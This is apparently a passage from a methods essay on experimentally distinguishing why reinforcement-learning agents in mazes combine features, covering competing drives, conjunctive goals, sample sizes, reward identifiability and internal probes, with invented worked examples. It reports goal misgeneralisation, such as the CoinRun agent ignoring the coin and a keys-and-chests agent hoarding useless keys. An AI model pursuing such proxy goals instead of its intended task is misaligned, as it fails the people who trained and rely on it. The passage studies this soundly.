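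The mouse's attraction to the corner was less consistent than expected from a simple drive. In a maze without walls, the mouse headed for the corner when it was near the edges, but showed no clear direction in the middle. Such mazes are very different from those in training, so this may be weak evidence about ordinary mazes. Still, an experimenter should measure each attraction alone before testing them against each other.

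### Hesitation, reversals and compromise paths

A person torn between two options may take longer to decide. A network like the mouse's does the same amount of computation at every step, so hesitation has to appear in its actions, as nearly equal probabilities for two turns or as steps back and forth. But an agent with a single goal may also waver between two equally good objects. The experimenter should therefore compare the mouse's behavior in the conflict with its behavior in a maze that has two identical pieces of cheese at equal distances.

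Reversals are more informative. If an agent discounts fixed values by path length, each step along the path to the cheese strengthens its preference for the cheese, because the cheese gets closer and the corner gets further away. Apart from random errors, it should not turn back. An agent whose attraction to the cheese depends on straight-line distance might turn back if the path first leads away from the cheese, because the attraction weakens as that distance grows.

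If an agent has no memory, the experimenter can look for reversals without running it, by drawing an arrow on each square to show the agent's most likely action there. If the arrows on two neighbouring squares point at each other, the agent would turn back there. Grietzer notes that choices at the decision square alone can't show whether the agent's priorities change as it moves, and recommends using such maps to check.

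A compromise path can show whether the drives add up or take turns. Suppose a junction has three passages. One leads to the cheese, one to the corner, and the middle one heads roughly towards both but is a dead end. Each drive gives a score of 3 to its own passage, 2 to the middle one and 0 to the other. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Passage | Cheese drive alone | Drives take turns | Scores add up |
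|---|---|---|---|
| To the cheese | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Middle | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| To the corner | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

If the agent adds the two drives' scores, it usually takes the dead end, which it would not usually take under either drive alone. An agent that plans a route to either place would have no reason to do so.

Two drives that add up can take an agent to a place that neither of them favours most. The mazes in which the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner are therefore consistent with a combination of the two goals, although Turner and colleagues took them as evidence that the mouse's goals are "not some combination" of the two. These mazes do rule out a mouse that always picks one of the two destinations and goes there.

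### Suppressing or retraining one drive

If the drives are separate, weakening one should leave the other intact. The mouse still went towards the corner after Mini and colleagues subtracted the cheese vector, which is consistent with separate drives but does not establish them. The subtraction often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and an agent with a single additive goal covering both cheese and the corner would also go to the corner if it could not see the cheese. It would be more convincing if the mouse still sought cheese when its corner drive was suppressed, but subtracting the corner vector did not suppress that drive.

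The experimenter could instead retrain the agent, which doesn't require knowing the network's internal channels. If the agent tends to go toward red objects and to the right, the experimenter could reward it for reaching randomly placed blue objects until it stops favoring red, then check whether it still goes right in an empty maze. If it doesn't, the two tendencies may have depended on each other.

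Brown and Young found that training on one feature can spill over and lower the value of another, which weakens this test. In their fitted model, training on a cross lowers the value of rings by about a sixth as much as it raises the value of crosses. Training on red slightly lowers the value of crosses and raises that of pluses. These side effects appeared in agents with a single stage of training, so they can occur without an earlier drive for new training to disrupt. Even if two tendencies are separate drives, then, retraining on one feature can weaken the tendency toward the other because the network represents the two features in related ways.

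If the drive to the right outlasts the drive to red, that also doesn't settle whether the agent has two drives or one goal with two terms, because features from earlier training can keep their value even under a single additive goal.

The experimenter can reduce the problem by retraining several copies of the agent for the same number of steps, teaching some to ignore red and others about an unrelated feature, such as the shape of a grey object. If the drive to the right weakens equally in all the copies, the likely cause is further training in general. If it weakens only in the copies that learned to ignore red, the two tendencies are connected, but the experimenter would still have to find out whether they share a goal or only a representation.

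## Choosing follow-up tests: colour by position and shape by count

An experimenter who finds an interaction rarely has time for every possible follow-up test. The table shows the expected results of eight of these tests if only one mechanism is at work. The predictions for scale, encoding and binding assume that the agent's goal is additive.

| Test, and what to record | Scale | Encoding | Binding failure | Conjunctive goal | Context-dependent goal | Competing drives |
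|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker distractor: interaction in log-odds | Absent | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains | Absent if the drives add up |
| Equal visibility: interaction in log-odds | Absent | Disappears | Remains | Remains | Remains | As before |
| Test object alone: interaction in log-odds | Absent | Remains | Disappears | Remains | Remains | As before |
| Recombination: approaches to a partial match when the other object has the missing feature | Rarer | Depends on what the agent detects | More frequent if it often swaps features | Unchanged | Depends on the gate | Rarer |
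| Compensation: response to extra of one feature and none of the other | Accepts | Accepts if it sees the extra | Accepts | Rejects if the goal is strict | Rejects | Accepts |
| Transfer: effect of a context cue on another gated object | None | Only if the cues look alike | None | None | Some | None |
| Paid switch, starting with the gate closed | Pays | Depends on what the agent detects | Pays | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
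| Conflict: visits to an empty right-hand side with the object on the left | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare | Rare | Frequent |

No single test separates all six readings. A conjunctive goal and a context-dependent goal are the hardest pair to tell apart, because the tests that separate them best, transfer and the paid switch, also take the most work.

### The order of the tests

The experimenter should first recalculate the interaction in log-odds to check the scale and inspect the agent's input image to check the encoding. Neither check requires running a new maze, and the later tests depend on both. Using a weaker distractor or a different floor requires new mazes but no new training. The transfer test and the paid switch usually require more training, which may change the goal under investigation, so the experimenter should run them last, on copies of the agent.

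Skipping the early checks can make a later result misleading. Ignoring an extra-red gem in the compensation test suggests a strictly conjunctive goal only if the agent can see that the gem is redder. An agent that almost never gives anything up to switch may just be at the flat bottom of the logistic curve.

The next test is for binding, because the three readings about motivation all assume that the agent knows which object has which features. Of these, it makes sense to test for competing drives first, because that only requires mazes with an empty side.

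This order is for drawing conclusions, but the experimenter can still run several quick tests in one batch. If the object was always on the right in training, an obvious possibility is that the agent learned to move right, so the first batch should include some mazes without the object.

### How many mazes a test needs

With n mazes in each cell, the standard error of an interaction in log-odds is

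√(Σ 1/(n·p·(1 − p))),

where the sum runs over the four cells and p is the rate in each. With 100 mazes per cell, this is 0.40 if every rate is 0.5. For the invented table, with rates of 0.88, 0.27, 0.27 and 0.02, it is about 0.87 before rounding and 0.84 with the rounded rates. The blue object on the left accounts for about three quarters of the variance. Giving that cell half of the 400 mazes reduces the standard error only to about 0.76, so it's better to weaken the distractor and bring the rates closer to 0.5.

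*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that the required sample also depends on the interaction's shape. An effect may reverse, disappear or merely weaken between the levels of the other factor. Suppose red adds 1 to the log-odds on the right. For an 80% chance of detecting the interaction at the 5% significance level, the contrast must be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires roughly these numbers:

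| Effect of red on the left | Contrast | Mazes per cell, rates near 0.5 | Mazes per cell, rates as in the invented table |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (reversed) | 2 | 30 | 150 |
| 0 (absent) | 1 | 125 | 600 |
| 0.5 (weaker) | 0.5 | 500 | 2,400 |

Brown and Young used 100 mazes per pair of objects. At that sample size, an experimenter would miss an interaction of 1 in a single agent about 30% of the time, even if every rate were near 0.5.

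The University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Estimation for Logistic Regression* distinguishes between detecting an interaction and estimating it reliably. Estimating it to within about 0.5 requires a standard error of 0.25. That takes 256 mazes per cell if the rates are near 0.5, and about 1,200 at the rates in the invented table.

Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a main effect. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains that in a balanced design, the interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect. If the interaction is also half as large, it is only a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so the experimenter needs 4² = 16 times as many mazes.

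More mazes can't replace more agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek ran over 10 million episodes, but they could see how much preferences varied with the random seed only because they had trained over 1,000 agents. Suppose the true interaction varies between agents with a standard deviation of 1, and every rate is near 0.5:

| Agents | Mazes per cell for each agent | Total mazes | Standard error of the average interaction |
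|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 0.32 |
| 40 | 100 | 16,000 | 0.17 |

### Colour by position: from first result to verdict

Suppose an experimenter ran 100 mazes per cell and got the invented table. The interaction is 0.09 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.84, so the goal could be additive or could include a large bonus for red objects on the right.

The experimenter first compares the agent's input images with and without the object. The object changes the same number of pixels on both sides and stands out equally well from the floor, so encoding is an unlikely explanation.

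To deal with scale, the experimenter uses matching. To bring the blue object's rate to 0.50, the distractor's pull has to fall by 1 on the right and by 3 on the left, so a blue object is worth about 2 more on the right. The experimenter then runs 400 mazes per cell:

| | Right | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Red adds 3.48 to the log-odds on the right and 1.99 on the left, so the interaction is about 1.5, with a standard error of 0.36. The first estimate, 0.09, was too imprecise to contradict this. Noisier choices on the left could still explain the difference, but they would weaken the effect of every feature there. To test this, the experimenter moves the blue object four squares closer, which raises the rate from 0.50 to 0.73 on both sides, so the noise seems to be about equal.

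The experimenter next removes the distractor and shortens the time limit on each side until the agent again reaches the blue object in half the mazes. Red then raises the rate to 0.96 on the right and 0.87 on the left, an interaction of 1.3. Binding failure therefore does not explain the result.

To test for competing drives, the experimenter puts a red object on the left and leaves the right side empty. The agent ends up on the right in 3% of mazes, no more often than it ends up on an empty left side when the object is on the right, so it has no general drive to the right.

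Two interpretations remain. The agent may value a red object on the right more than the sum of the values it places on each feature separately. Or it may care less about whether an object is red when it is on the left, without wanting the object to be elsewhere (a partial gate).

The experimenter therefore adds a switch that moves an object from the left to the same distance on the right. A copy of the agent has learned to use switches in a separate task, where they open doors. If the goal is conjunctive, the move is worth 2 for a blue object and 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 for a red one. Suppose the walk to the switch costs 2.75 in the same units. The logistic rule then predicts how often the agent will use the switch:

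| Reading | Red object | Blue object | Dummy switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive goal | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Context-dependent goal | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

If the experimenter finds 0.66, 0.34 and 0.07, these results indicate a conjunctive goal. The difference in log-odds between red and blue is 1.3, close to the bonus of 1.5 from the matched mazes, although the agent was making a different kind of choice.

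Suppose the agent uses all three switches in about 6% of mazes. This looks like a context-dependent goal, unless the agent also fails the separate task. If it uses the switch in that task only 10% of the time, it has probably not learned to plan with switches, and both readings remain possible.

The experimenter could try a transfer test next, but a negative result would be inconclusive because some gates are specific to one object. The best the experimenter could then report is that red matters more on the right by about 1.5 in log-odds, for an unknown reason. This is enough to predict the agent's choices when the experimenter fixes each object's position, but not when the agent can move objects.

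### Shape by count

A second invented agent learned in mazes that always contained three stars, where touching any star ended the run with a reward. The experimenter crosses shape with count and records how often the agent touches a test object before the distractor:

| | Three | One |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Circles | 0.49 | 0.20 |

Extra copies produce more accidental contact, so shape and count may interact even though the contrast in rates is only 0.06. An agent that touches a single object by accident in 20% of mazes would touch at least one of three independent copies in 1 − 0.8³ = 49%. The contact rates for circles therefore give no evidence that the agent pursues them.

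To correct for accidents, let a be the rate of accidental contact and d the rate at which the agent reaches an object deliberately. The observed rate is d + (1 − d)·a, so d = (observed rate − a)/(1 − a). With this correction, d is 0.90 for three stars, 0.50 for one star and about zero for circles. The corrected contrast is 0.40, so accidental contact had hidden most of the interaction. Accidental contacts with copies close together are not independent, because an agent that misses one copy will probably miss its neighbour too. The experimenter should therefore measure a with three invisible objects in the same arrangement.

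Extra copies also shorten the distance to the nearest one. If distances are spread evenly between 0 and 12 steps, a single star is 6 steps away on average, while the nearest of three is 3 steps away. Only an agent that pursues stars benefits from this, so the shorter distance creates an interaction between shape and count even if the agent doesn't care about number.

Suppose the experimenter keeps the nearest star at the same distance, and the corrected rates are 0.75 for three stars and 0.50 for one. The odds are then 3 with three stars and 1 with one. The choice rule predicts this result if the stars are separate, equally attractive options, because each adds the same amount to the odds. The agent's goal therefore seems to be to reach any star, with the number of stars mattering only because more stars give it more chances to reach one.

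An experimenter could still ask whether an agent would collect more than one star if it could. It might want each star, or it might want a set of three and have no use for an incomplete one. To find out, the experimenter lets the run continue after the first star and puts two groups behind separate doors, so that the agent makes a single choice. The groups should be equally easy to collect and have the same total area, or the agent may respond to effort or size. If each star is worth 1 in the second column and a set of three is worth 3 in the last, the rates for choosing the larger group are:

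| Choice | Wants any one star | Wants each star | Wants a set of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stars or one | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Three stars or two | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Four stars or three | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

If each additional star is worth less than the last, the values in the middle column fall steadily from top to bottom. They peak at three only if the agent's goal is a set.

### Keys and chests

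Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment in which the numbers of objects mattered. Their agent moved through a maze with keys and chests. It picked up any key it touched, and touching a chest opened it and used up one key. The agent earned a reward only for opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could use every key it collected. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had apparently learned to treat each key as a goal, rather than to collect only as many as it needed.

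The agent occasionally tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in the top right corner of the image. This is also an encoding problem, because the experimenter counts only the keys in the maze, while the agent may respond to all the keys in the image.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built a similar environment with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test. A full crossed design would add the two cells with equal numbers. An agent that wants to open chests, and wastes no time on spare keys, should collect whichever number is smaller. An agent that wants keys should collect them all:

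| Maze | Keys collected by an agent that wants open chests | Keys collected by an agent that wants keys |
|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 3 |
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 3 | 3 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 3 | 10 |
| 10 keys, 10 chests | 10 | 10 |

The interaction contrast is 10 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 7 for the agent that wants open chests, as intended, and 10 − 10 − 3 + 3 = 0 for the agent that wants keys, a misgeneralised goal. Because the intended goal can produce an interaction, an experimenter should work out what that goal predicts before treating an interaction as a sign that something went wrong.

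The two agents behave the same in three of the four cells, so training has to include mazes with many keys and few chests to tell them apart. In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training led to the wrong goal until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the two goals. For a mouse that could learn to seek either cheese or the dish under it, about 1% was enough.

### What behaviour cannot settle

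Several mechanisms may act at once, so a test can rule one out as the only cause without showing that it contributes nothing. In the colour-by-position case, removing the distractor reduced the interaction from 1.5 to 1.3. The difference of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.5, so misbinding may have contributed nothing or as much as 1.2.

CoinRun is an example of how a clear result can hide a weaker tendency. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent that could not see a randomly placed coin would hit it by accident. Their agents hit the coin more often than this, even when it had always been at the end of the course in training. An agent that generally ignores the coin may therefore still be slightly attracted to it.

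A more basic limit is that different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose an agent starts on the left and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step. Under reward A, it gets 1 for reaching the object on either side. Under reward B, it also

- gets 0.9 for entering the right-hand half,
- loses 0.1 for each further step there, and
- loses 1 for leaving that half or for ending the run there.

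After discounting, these extra amounts add up to zero whatever the agent does, so the two rewards lead to the same choices. But under reward B, the step that reaches an object on the right gives 1 − 1 = 0, while the step that reaches one on the left gives 1. The agent's choices therefore show only how the total rewards of the available paths compare, not whether its reward for reaching an object depends on position.

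This is an example of potential shaping. A function Φ assigns a number to each state, and every step from state s to state s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where γ is the discount factor. Here, Φ is 1 in the right-hand half and 0 elsewhere, including after the run ends.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its reward. If the agent chooses by a logistic rule, complete knowledge of its behaviour in one environment leaves only two kinds of ambiguity. The reward could differ by potential shaping, or by how it is divided among an action's possible results, as long as the average stays the same. For example, if an action leads to a red object or a blue object with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of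 2 and 0. An agent that always takes the best action reveals less, because its choices show only which actions are best and not by how much.

Langosco and colleagues cite a distinction by Amin and Singh that helps identify which ambiguities testing in more mazes can remove. Some reward functions lead to the same choices in every environment, for instance when one is a positive multiple of the other. Others agree only in the environments tested so far. If the experimenter changes the maze so that the action always leads to the blue object, that action is worth 1 under the first pair of rewards and 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues suggest combining data from several environments. They also prove that a reward function inferred in one environment may give no guidance in another where actions have different results.

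Assumptions can also remove some of the ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour determines a reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the current state and the way actions change the state meets a certain condition. Reward B depends on more than the current state, because the agent receives it for crossing a line. An experimenter who sees only behaviour can't check whether the agent's own reward does too.

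What an agent does also depends on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how each works for its usual patients. An observer wants to predict which it would choose for patients whose blood pressure has been changed by a second drug. Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the difference in utility between the treatments could be anywhere from −1 to 1. An observer who learns everything they can from the usual patients can narrow this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. The AI could still prefer either treatment, depending on what it believes about the cause of the disease. Similarly, an agent that ignores a switch in a maze may not want the switch's effect, or may not believe the switch has that effect.

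### What internal measurements could add

Internal measurements can help separate an agent's goal from its perception. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through a grid described in text. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the model's internal map of the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many errors may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a different goal. But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, so the share of errors caused by the map is probably lower than 57.9%.

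In a grid without a door, the same agent also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. Behaviour alone can't show whether the agent wanted the key or expected to need it. The decoder couldn't show this either, because it covered only the agent, the goal, walls and open squares. An experimenter would need to decode what the agent expects the key to do.

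Changing the agent's internal activity is a stronger test than decoding it, because a decoder can find information that the agent doesn't use. In GPT-OSS-20B, changing the activity affected the model's moves only when the researchers changed all the layers at once. Channel resampling gave clearer results in the cheese-seeking mouse. But when Mini and colleagues tried to direct the mouse to chosen squares, editing all eleven channels that track the cheese worked only slightly better than editing one. Their measure of how reliably the mouse took the direct path rose from 0.647 to 0.695.

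To distinguish the two remaining readings of the colour-by-position case, the experimenter could run an internal version of the transfer test. They would find activity that differs between objects on the left and on the right, then replace the left-side activity with the right-side activity while the object stays on the left. If this makes red matter more, they can repeat the swap with another object whose value also depends on its side. A general gate should affect both objects, while a bonus for red objects on the right should affect only the first. As in the behavioural transfer test, a gate specific to red objects would give the same result as a bonus.

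When the experimenter fixes the side, the agent's choices can't be used to compare left with right. The critic's estimates of future reward can, but they may reflect a different goal from the actor's. In CoinRun, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall that the actor ran through.
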